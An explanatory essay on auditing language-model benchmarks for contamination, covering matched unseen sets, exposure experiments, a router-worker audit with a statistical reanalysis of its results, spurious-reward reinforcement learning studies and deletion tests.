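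The most reliable way to get exchangeable sets is to take one pool of items, split it at random before training, and keep one part out of the training data. Because the split is random, the parts differ systematically only in whether the model was trained on them. Whoever trains the model or publishes the benchmark has to plan for this.

An auditor who starts later can commission a new set of matching items, such as GSM1k, but the writers can only match the features they think of. Braun's third construction uses a text collection whose publishers drew the training and held-out parts from the same source, such as the Pile, which is large and public. This can also fail, because documents in some sections of the Pile are in date order.

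Auditors can check exchangeability with a blind classifier, a program that learns to sort items into the two sets without consulting the audited model's answers. The auditor trains it on some of the items and tests it on the rest. Braun's classifier uses features such as length, punctuation, short runs of characters, and how probable a separate language model finds the text. An accuracy of about 0.5 is chance. These are Braun's results:

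| Sets compared | How the sets were formed | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia passages) | Before and after a date | 0.855–0.856 |
| The Pile (GitHub and Wikipedia sections) | Training and held-out parts | 0.490–0.521 |
| PiQA test items | Random split before training | 0.508–0.515 |

The TruthfulQA twin passed a similar check. Haimes and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to tell the new questions from the old ones, and its accuracy of 53.7% was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Braun proposes the same check for GSM8K and GSM1k but hasn't run it.

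Two sets may differ in difficulty even if a simple classifier can't separate them. Two arithmetic problems can look alike even though one contains a trap, and the classifier may not detect the trap. A classifier can also separate two sets by features that don't affect difficulty, such as the names of the people in the problems.

Auditors therefore need to test directly whether the two sets are equally difficult, ideally with models older than the benchmark. But Haimes and colleagues point out that such models are less capable than current ones and may not be available. A weak model may fail most questions in both sets, in which case its scores are little evidence of which set is harder for a strong model.

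Comparing scores on seen and unseen items misses inflation that spreads to the unseen items, even when the two sets are perfectly matched. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, and its accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves. An auditor who compared the halves would have found almost no inflation.

An auditor needs a different benchmark for the same task to tell whether a gain like this is specific to one benchmark. ConStat allows the use of such a benchmark, but the results can be misleading, as with Phi-2 on MathQA.

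### Why sets split by date usually fail

The easiest way to get unseen items is to collect new ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this takes less effort than other kinds of matched control for teams that already have a steady supply of recently completed work. It advises them to keep the prompt, tools, retries and scoring the same for both sets. Even then, newer items can differ in topic, vocabulary and difficulty. Braun's classifier could easily separate the two parts of WikiMIA without any information on what the model had memorised.

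Score gaps between old and new items are hard to interpret. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model whose training data ended in July 2024 solved 58.5% of the 1983 to 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025. The 22-point gap could exist because the model had memorized some of the older problems or because the 2025 problems were harder.

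The paper's preferred explanation is that the new problems are harder. The model's reasoning converged, meaning that it settled on an answer instead of running on, for 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones. When it converged, it got all the new problems right, compared with 90.3% of the old ones. These figures give the explanation some support, but a model that has partly memorised a problem may also settle on its answer sooner, so the lower rate of convergence on the new problems could also come from not having memorised them.

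The paper reports a trace of memorization in the problems where the model's reasoning didn't converge, because the model still got 6.6% of the old ones right and none of the 19 new ones. But if its true success rate on the new ones were also 6.6%, it would get all 19 wrong about 27% of the time.

One test is to run a model that predates all the problems on both sets. If it shows the same gap, the new problems are probably harder. This isn't possible for competitions that go back to 1983, because no language model is that old. Benchmark authors could avoid this issue by setting aside a random part of the items at release, as Braun recommends.

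### Exposure that leaves the score unchanged

This standard can pass a benchmark whose items were all in the training data, because exposure sometimes has no effect on the score. The effect depends on how often the items appeared, how large the model is, and what it trained on afterwards. Someone who judges benchmarks by provenance may object to passing such a benchmark.

Bordt and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by training models of four sizes, each on the Chinchilla amount of text. They tested the models on a mix of seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Accuracy, in percent, rose with the number of copies of each question:

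| Model size (parameters) | Unseen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Even the effect of 144 copies can disappear if the model then trains on enough fresh text. In the smallest model, it was gone after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount. But part of the effect remained when Bordt and colleagues instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens. Questions spread evenly through training had more effect than those concentrated near the end, which is worrying because a widely copied benchmark would probably appear throughout the data.

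One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier steps by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, the factor is 0.99997, so about 5% of an early contribution remains after 100,000 steps.

Forgetting was faster than this in the experiments. Bordt and colleagues applied the same calculation to larger models and estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten individual examples from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B those from the first 10%. They call this a heuristic because early examples can still influence a model by changing the course of later training.

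Exposure has a different effect when a model must write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. With up to ten copies, accuracy stayed close to that of an unexposed model, which was almost zero for models this small. At around 100 copies, it jumped to near its maximum. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to prefer the right option, but a memorised solution may be hundreds of tokens long, and one wrong token can make the rest of the solution wrong.

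For almost all the models, even a single copy pushed the loss on the test solutions below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimate unlimited training on clean text would reach. Loss measures how improbable a text is according to the model. An auditor looking for exposure would therefore call these models contaminated, even though comparing accuracy would reveal nothing. When the researchers changed the numbers in the problems, accuracy was about zero regardless of how many copies were in the training data, so testing on unseen items did reveal inflated scores where they existed.

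Fine-tuning and sampling choices can also change the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test solutions in lightly exposed models but raised it in heavily exposed ones. Temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses each token, had an even larger effect. With 1,000 copies of the test set in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, to about the level of an unexposed model. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the score fell more for long solutions than for short ones.

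These findings are a good reason to measure the effect of exposure directly, because the same number of copies can add dozens of points to one model's score and nothing to another's. They also mean that a clean result applies only to one model under one set of test conditions. The auditor has to repeat the comparison for the next model, whose training may have included the items more often or closer to the end.

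## The view that a benchmark is clean when damaged questions never beat intact ones

Writing a matched unseen set takes a lot of work, and auditors must also show that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Song, An and colleagues avoid both problems in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* by using only the benchmark's own questions, intact and damaged. If a model keeps doing better on the damaged questions than on the intact ones, they suspect it is drawing on some memory of the benchmark.

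Song and colleagues look for damaged questions that beat intact ones because they doubt that developers can keep benchmark material out of training. They define contamination more broadly than most, including paraphrases, pieces of solutions, online discussions and model-written variants if these point towards the right answer. The paper's title compares benchmarks to the exams that decide careers in a bureaucracy. Song and colleagues argue that the stakes give developers a reason to train models for the benchmarks.

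### How the audit works

The audit splits answering between two roles. A router reads the question and writes a message about it, and a worker reads only that message and chooses an answer. The same model plays both roles, so differences between models can't affect the handover.

In the clean condition, one router passes on the question, the answer options and any constraints as fully as it can, without giving the answer. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers work on the original question in parallel. Each is told to delete some useful information, rewrite the question and add irrelevant material. The worker receives all their messages combined into one text. In every condition, the worker must reply with a single option letter.

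In the clean condition, the intact question also passes through a router. If the worker read the original directly, a difference in scores could come from the handover rather than the damage.

Suppose the problem is to find when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. One router might drop only the departure time, and another only the journey length. The worker needs both messages to solve the problem, so adding routers repairs some of the damage. If each router independently keeps each fact half the time, at least one of m routers keeps a given fact with probability 1 − 0.5ᵐ. Both facts then reach the worker 25% of the time with one router, 77% with three and over 99% with nine. On a clean benchmark, the noisy score should rise towards the clean score as the number of routers grows, but it shouldn't go much above the clean score.

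Song and colleagues measure departures from this pattern as follows:

gain = accuracy in the noisy condition − accuracy in the clean condition

positive excess = the gain if it is above zero, and otherwise zero

A violation is any noisy setting in which a model's gain is above zero, so one extra right answer is enough. A model's violation breadth is its number of violations across the nine settings.

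They also count the questions that flip from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The gain is the difference between these two counts, divided by the number of questions.

### Why damage shouldn't raise the score

The argument for the standard starts with S, the information in a question that helps to answer it. Router number j passes on Dⱼ, which is some part of S, along with irrelevant material Uⱼ. With m routers, the worker receives

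T = D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₘ ∪ U₁ ∪ … ∪ Uₘ

where ∪ means that the contents are combined. Every D is a part of S, so the useful information in T can't exceed S, however many routers there are. The irrelevant material, on the other hand, can keep growing.

Song and colleagues then make two assumptions about a worker with no memory of the benchmark. Its chance of answering correctly never falls when it gets more useful information, and never rises when it gets more noise. It follows that, for each question,

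P(correct in the noisy condition) ≤ P(correct in the clean condition) + ε

The term ε allows for an imperfect clean router, which may leave out a detail that the noisy routers preserve between them. The noisy text could then be more useful. Averaging over all the questions gives the same limit for the expected gain. If the clean router passes on nearly everything, ε should be small, so noisy scores may fluctuate around the clean score but shouldn't systematically exceed it.

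This resembles the basic result in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. But that result concerns how much information is available, and a language model doesn't always use that information well, so Song and colleagues need their assumptions about the worker. They also need the routers to add nothing useful, so the derivation treats everything a router adds as noise. They don't estimate ε, but they count every gain above zero as a violation, which in effect sets ε to zero.

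### How memory could make damaged questions easier

To allow for contamination, Song and colleagues add a second term to the worker's chance of success:

P(correct) = (chance based on the text alone) + ψ(κ)

Here κ is the overlap between the text the worker receives and the benchmark-related material that may have been in the model's training data. The function ψ measures how much memory helps the model, and it never decreases as the overlap grows. Each extra router may add another fragment that matches something in memory. If the fragments together help more through memory than the damage hurts, the noisy score can exceed the clean one.

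The intact question should also overlap with the material the model remembers, so a damaged version has no obvious reason to trigger that memory more strongly. Song and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may have trained on reworded questions and pieces of solutions instead of the originals, in which case rewritten fragments could be a closer match. Or the developer may have trained the model not to respond to the original questions or certain keywords, without blocking other versions.

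*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) provides independent evidence that models can assemble memories from fragments. It reports that, during training, overlapping pieces of several slightly different passages add up to memorisation of one reference passage. But this doesn't show that combining fragments in a prompt makes a model recall the passage.

The paper tests three hypotheses:

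1. If the model has met material close to the benchmark, or the developer has blocked only the original items, combining several noisy messages will produce above-baseline gains in some settings.
2. Models will differ in how large their gains are and how many settings show them, even when their benchmark scores are similar.
3. As the number of routers grows, wrong-to-right flips will rise and right-to-wrong flips will fall, until there are more of the former.

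### Results for 12 models

Song and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from a public multiple-choice benchmark and used the same questions throughout. They don't name the benchmark, so readers can't check how widely its questions have circulated. They tested 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Seed families, which gives 1,200 pairs of a model and a question in each setting. The last column below follows from the flip counts:

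| Noisy routers | Models above their clean score | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 12 | 112 | 150 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 120 | 145 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 6 of 12 | 138 | 154 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 7 of 12 | 121 | 158 | −3.1 |
| 5 | 7 of 12 | 137 | 135 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 7 of 12 | 118 | 139 | −1.8 |
| 7 | 8 of 12 | 120 | 144 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 10 of 12 | 150 | 110 | +3.3 |
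| 9 | 8 of 12 | 180 | 116 | +5.3 |

With one noisy router, damage lowered the average score by about three points, as expected. Adding routers led more models to beat their clean scores, up to 10 of 12 with eight routers. The gains among models that beat their clean scores also tended to be larger with more routers, averaging 6.6 points with eight and 8.6 with nine.

Song and colleagues conclude that above-baseline gains are not isolated outliers. Such gains appeared in 62 of the 108 combinations of model and router count. But 15 of the 62 were gains of a single question, and the average score across all 12 models was clearly above the clean baseline only with eight or nine routers.

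The flips changed direction as Song and colleagues had predicted. With one router, 38 more answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and with nine routers, 64 more flipped from wrong to right. Song and colleagues argue that random fluctuation wouldn't produce such a trend. But the trend is the same evidence as the rise in scores, because the gain is the difference between the two kinds of flip. The flip counts do show changes that cancel out in the average. With five routers, the average score hardly moved, yet 272 of the 1,200 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

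Two models' scores make the totals harder to interpret. Qwen3.5-122B got none of the 100 questions right with three to seven routers, and Qwen3.5-35B got none right with six to eight. Even guessing should produce some right answers on a multiple-choice test, so lost information can't explain these scores. The models may have given answers that the scoring software couldn't read.

These zeros added as many as 55 right-to-wrong flips to a single setting. Leaving both models out makes the trend smoother. Among the other ten, wrong-to-right flips rose from 87 with one router to 116 with nine, and right-to-wrong flips fell from 107 to 89. Wrong-to-right flips outnumbered right-to-wrong flips in every setting with five or more routers. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the two models with zeros. However, more routers also give the worker more versions of the question to compare, which could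 help without any memory.

### Differences between models

The models differed both in how often they beat their clean scores and in how far they rose above them. These six show the range:

| Model | Clean score (%) | Violation breadth | Largest gain (points) | Average gain over nine settings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 52 | 9 of 9 | 7 | +4 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 75 | 8 of 9 | 5 | +2 |
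| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 7 of 9 | 17 | +4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 16 | 5 of 9 | 26 | +4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39 | 2 of 9 | 15 | −23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 52 | 1 of 9 | 1 | −7 |

Qwen3-Next-80B scored above its clean score in every setting, but never by more than seven points. Qwen3.5-35B exceeded its clean score in only five settings, but with nine routers its score rose from 16% to 42%. Song and colleagues therefore treat the breadth and size of the gains as two dimensions of sensitivity to contamination. The average gain alone does not show this difference, because it is about four points for both models.

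If the gains come from fragments accumulating, a model's score should generally rise with the number of routers. DeepSeek-V3.2 roughly followed this pattern, going from 47% with one router to 63% with eight, against a clean score of 55%. Qwen3-8B didn't follow it, scoring 62% with seven routers, 48% with eight, and just below its clean score of 46% with nine.

### How much confidence a score deserves

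Song and colleagues use "score confidence" to mean how credibly a benchmark score indicates a model's ability beyond the test. They define it as falling when the gap widens between the benchmark score and the score the model would get if contamination were excluded as far as possible. They define "contamination sensitivity" as the rate at which accuracy rises when the model starts to receive cues related to the benchmark. An auditor can't observe either quantity directly, so the audit uses the number of routers as a stand-in for the strength of the cues.

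Qwen3-Next-80B and DeepSeek-Chat both scored 52% in the clean condition, so they would rank equally on that score. But Qwen3-Next-80B beat its clean score in all nine noisy settings, while DeepSeek-Chat did so in only one. On Song and colleagues' interpretation, this makes the 52% less credible as a measure of Qwen3-Next-80B's general ability.

A buyer can't use the audit to work out a corrected score. The gain measures how much better the model did on damaged questions, not how much exposure raised its score on intact ones. If the gain is seven points, exposure could have raised the score on intact questions by more or less than seven.

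A model that doesn't gain from damaged questions may still be contaminated. The derivation shows only that a model with no memory of the benchmark shouldn't systematically gain from damage. A model that had memorised the exact wording of the questions, for example, might not gain either, because damage could disrupt its recall and lower its score. DeepSeek-Chat's result is consistent with both a clean benchmark and this kind of memory.

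The idea that equal scores can deserve different amounts of trust comes partly from the same team's earlier work. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One version might instruct the model to give only the option letter, and another might instruct it to be cautious and check its answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5 had nearly the same average score (67.3% and 66.8%), but Gemini's overall score varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points compared with 1.5 for GLM-4.5.

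*CreditAudit* grades each model's stability from AAA to BBB. It doesn't try to detect contamination, and argues that you generally can't tell from a correct answer whether the model remembered it or worked it out. The router-worker audit instead looks for an indirect sign of contamination. *CreditAudit*'s results also help in judging the size of the gains, because harmless prompt changes made scores on individual benchmarks vary with standard deviations of 1.3 to 11 points.

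Song and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep using benchmark scores but add an explicit audit of how sensitive each score is to contamination. They accept that finding the right answer in an exam format is a real and useful skill, whether or not it carries over to unfamiliar problems, but they object to treating exam results as a pure measure of ability.

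## Do gains above the clean control show memory?

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song and colleagues interpret gains on damaged questions as a sign that the model remembers something about the benchmark. But a model could also gain by luck, because something went wrong in the clean condition, or because the noisy condition had some other advantage. They published the scores and flips for all 108 combinations of model and router count, which are enough to check some of these explanations. They report no significance tests, so the tests here and the averages for groups of models are new calculations from their tables.

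### How much luck could explain

Apart from the two Qwen3.5 models that scored zero, each model changed about 20 of its 100 answers in a typical setting. If damage made no difference, each changed answer would be as likely to become right as to become wrong, and the gain would have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. Positive gains would then average about √20 × √(2/π) = 3.6 points, or slightly more if gains of exactly zero are excluded. The ten models' positive gains averaged 5.0 points, so chance alone could produce gains nearly as large as the typical one.

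Some gains were much larger. With eight routers, Llama-3.3-70B had 17 wrong-to-right flips and 4 right-to-wrong flips, and the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.007. Qwen3.5-35B had 38 against 12 with nine routers, for a p-value of about 0.0003. Either result would be convincing if it were the only comparison, but an auditor who makes 108 comparisons should expect a few small p-values by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. These are the six strongest gains:

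| Model | Noisy routers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3 | 28 | 6 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 | 38 | 12 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 21 | 4 | 0.0009 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5 | 30 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 24 | 8 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8 | 17 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.78 |

Only two gains have p-values below 0.05 after the correction, and both belong to Qwen3.5-35B. The correction is strict, however, and chance probably doesn't explain all the gains, because ten have uncorrected p-values below 0.05 and chance would produce about three at most. But half of those ten come from the two Qwen3.5 models.

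The number of settings in which a model beats its clean score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all nine comparisons use the same clean score. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 52% in the clean condition and between 53% and 59% in the noisy ones. If chance lowered its clean score by a few points, that alone could account for all nine gains. None of the gains is significant on its own, and the smallest uncorrected p-value is 0.14. Running the clean condition several times would show how much the score varies.

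### A clean condition that may have failed

Qwen3.5-35B's clean score was 16%, below the 20% of Llama-3.2-3B, a model about a tenth of its size. A technical fault, such as lost messages or unreadable answers, probably caused Qwen's scores of zero in three of the noisy settings.

The same fault may have spoiled some of Qwen3.5-35B's clean answers. If so, its clean score would be too low, and any setting where the fault was rarer would show a gain. The only two gains that remain after the correction depend on this clean score, which is the least trustworthy in the study. The raw answers would show whether the fault affected it.

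Without the two Qwen3.5 models, the trend towards wrong-to-right flips remains. These are the other ten models' totals in each setting:

| Noisy routers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 107 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 87 | 103 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 110 | 109 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 103 | 108 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 107 | 86 | +2.1 |
| 6 | 118 | 84 | +3.4 |
| 7 | 120 | 89 | +3.1 |
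| 8 | 121 | 80 | +4.1 |
| 9 | 116 | 89 | +2.7 |

A clean score that was low by chance can't explain this trend, because it would raise the gains in all nine settings equally. On average, the ten models scored 4.5 points higher with seven to nine routers than with one to three. Seven improved and three got worse. A paired t-test across the models gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is moderate evidence of a real effect.

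Restoring deleted information should only bring the average back up to the clean score, so it doesn't explain why the average was about three points above that score with seven to nine routers.

### One clean message against nine noisy ones

The comparison is also uneven because the clean condition has only one router. That router can ruin a question by dropping an answer option or miscopying a number, whereas nine routers are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

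Several versions of a question may also help a model even when they add no information. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that giving a model the same prompt twice raised accuracy for all the models and benchmarks tested, as long as the models answered without reasoning first. On the custom task NameIndex, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21.33% to 97.33%. Three copies often did substantially better than two on the custom tasks. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated content.

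This matters because the worker in the audit must reply with a single letter, so it cannot reason in its answer. But the evidence on repetition is mixed. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) tested five models on three reading comprehension datasets, repeating the question up to five times within a prompt. Accuracy rose by as much as 6% for some models, but the improvement was not significant.

The routers might also do some of the solving. Song and colleagues describe telling the clean router not to give the final answer, but they mention no such ban for the noisy routers. A noisy router that rewrites a question may partly solve it and hint at the answer, and using nine routers gives this more chances to happen. The worker could then choose the answer that most of the rewrites hint at.

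Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two options, and each router's message favours the right one 55% of the time. If the messages are independent, the majority of nine messages will be right 62% of the time, a gain of seven points over a single message without any memory of the benchmark.

Four more controls would help to separate these explanations from memory:

- Run one to nine clean routers. If nine clean messages beat one by as much as nine noisy messages do, the gain comes from having several messages.
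- Give the worker the original question directly. A much higher score than in the clean condition would show that the clean router loses information.
- Run the audit on questions that nobody has published. Gains of the same size there would show that the audit can produce them without exposure.
- Train a model on some of the test questions and audit it. If this planted leak doesn't increase the gains, they are a poor sign of contamination.

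Other audits have included checks like the last two. Opoku and Banahene planted a leak to test their audit, and Shihab and colleagues also ran theirs on uncontaminated models to count false alarms. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the router-worker audit or a reply to it.

### When random rewards raise a score

Reinforcement learning researchers have debated a very similar inference and tested it on questions the models can't have seen. In this kind of training, a model attempts questions and software rewards the correct answers, which makes similar answers more likely in future. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards at random instead. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they shouldn't teach a model any mathematics.

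Even random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or got worse with random rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before the extra training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were more often correct, and random-reward training eventually raised their share to over 90%. When the researchers made the model start each answer with a statement that it would use Python, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any extra training.

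The training method, GRPO, can strengthen habits even when rewards are random. It samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. Random rewards would raise and lower probabilities equally on average, but GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far each probability can move from its old value, can upset that balance.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of clipping. If a token has a probability of 0.85 and the clipping limit is 20% in either direction, the lower limit is 0.68 and the upper limit is 1.02. Clipping can affect the token when its probability falls too low, but the upper limit has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. This creates a net push towards tokens that are already very likely. The imbalance doesn't arise for a token with a probability of 0.5, whose limits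 are 0.4 and 0.6.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. But clipping would strengthen a memorised answer just as it strengthens a habit of writing code, so the gain could still come from memory. Checking this requires finding out what the model was likely to write before it was trained on random rewards.

### Wu and colleagues' test for memory

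Wu and colleagues compared two explanations for the gain. Qwen may have memorised MATH-500, or it may be good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training. They first checked for memory by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. They measured how often a model reproduced the rest word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. These are the results in percent:

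| Benchmark | Problems | Rest reproduced, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rest reproduced, Llama3.1-8B | Right answer from 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Right answer from full problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
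| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Qwen reproduced the missing text of over half the MATH-500 problems, but none from the two newest sets. Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 39.2% of the time. It is hard to see how a model could do that without exposure to the problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation sets are so similar.

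The comparison of answers is less clear. The Llama model in the table got only 1.6% of the full MATH-500 problems right, so its low score on truncated ones is weak evidence about memory. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions got 43.6% of the full problems right and 15.0% of those cut to 60%, still far below Qwen's rate.

Qwen3, the next generation, showed the same pattern. Its 14-billion-parameter base model reproduced 43.6% of the missing text on MATH-500, while the version with further training reproduced 7.4%. The further-trained model may still have the text memorized but be less likely to continue a truncated question.

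Wu and colleagues then built a clean benchmark called RandomCalculation. A program combines numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. The researchers trained models on 700 problems and tested them on another 300, first with five steps and then with ten.

The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be given. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. If b is the right answer, a is the model's answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the reward is

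r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

For example, an answer of 50.4 when the right answer is 50 earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.004 = 0.796.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were marginal, fading as the problems went from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers ruined performance quickly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the large gain on MATH-500 came mainly from memorised problems.

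They also compared the wording of the model's answers before and after training with random rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They interpret the higher overlap as a sign that training helped the model retrieve answers it already knew. But the overlap may also be higher because the model solves ordinary competition problems in a more consistent way than long random expressions.

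### Why the clean benchmark doesn't settle it

This design is much stronger than the router-worker audit's because it includes problems that no model could have memorised. However, RandomCalculation isn't matched to MATH-500. MATH-500 contains competition problems in algebra, geometry and other subjects, while RandomCalculation contains only long calculations and uses a different kind of reward. A habit such as setting up a problem in code might help with only one of them. The kind of problem, as well as the lack of exposure, could therefore explain why there was no gain on RandomCalculation.

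AIME offers a closer match between old and new problems. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, all rewards except correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. We would expect this pattern if the models remembered the older problems, but each year has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain is about three problems.

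The size of the original gain is also in doubt, because the starting score was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation, and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards raised the model's score to roughly what it already scored without the template. They accept that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format.

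Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below the official or standardised ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even an irrelevant prompt beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4% on MATH-500.

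As with Qwen3.5-35B's clean score, a depressed baseline can create a gain here. Memory could still have inflated the 72.2% that Qwen scored without the template. The truncated problems are good evidence of exposure, but they don't show that exposure caused the 21-point gain.

### Gains on problems nobody had published

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that the gains show memory, but other studies have found similar effects without it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) concludes that contamination isn't necessary for these unusual training results. It points to two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, on which the models showed no sign of contamination but were already strong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they make fewer mistakes for training to reward.

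The most direct challenge comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They gave random rewards to OLMo-2, an open model, at different stages of its original training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. At the end of pretraining, the model started at 2.5% and gained only 4.3 points on average. Shortly afterwards, once the developers had begun training it on a more selective mixture of data, it started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

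In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The model can't have been recalling answers to the training questions, because it was given random tokens instead. Mao and colleagues suggest that it may have become better at using skills it already had, or learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

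These gains are erratic. Across 12 stages in the later part of OLMo-2's training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded ten points at only three stages. The result also involves a model other than Qwen and problems easier than those in MATH-500, so it doesn't show that Qwen's gain on MATH-500 had nothing to do with memory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

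A gain under random rewards is not by itself evidence of leaked test items if it also occurs on newly created items. Mao and colleagues rule out memory of the test items themselves, but soft contamination, or training on near-equivalents of those items, could still have contributed to the gains. OLMo-2's later training data included material chosen for particular tasks, and school arithmetic problems are easy to imitate.

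## Does answering an incomplete question show memory?

In a deletion test, an auditor removes information that a model needs and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. Wu and colleagues did this by cutting MATH-500 problems short and asking models to supply the rest. A model that answers correctly may have seen the item before, or it may have guessed well.

The auditor therefore needs to know how often a model would succeed without having seen the items. Call this guessing rate g. If a model remembers a fraction m of the items and guesses the rest at the rate g, its success rate on the incomplete items is

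r = m + (1 − m) × g, so m = (r − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose a model fills 57% of the gaps correctly. If the gaps are impossible to guess, it remembers 57% of the items, but if it had a 40% chance of guessing each gap without remembering the item, it remembers only about 28%. These estimates assume that recall always gives the right answer and that the remembered items are no easier to guess than the others.

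Auditors use several forms of deletion, and the baseline that first comes to mind is usually too low:

| What the auditor deletes | What the model must supply | Baseline often assumed | Why it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong option | Its exact text | Almost zero | Question writers tend to pick predictable wrong answers |
| A key word in the question | The word | Almost zero | The rest of the sentence narrows the choice |
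| The question | The right option | Random guessing | Right and wrong options often differ in style or content |
| The image | The right answer | Random guessing | The wording and general knowledge give hints |
| The code | The path of the file to fix | Almost zero | The bug report and the project's usual layout suggest it |

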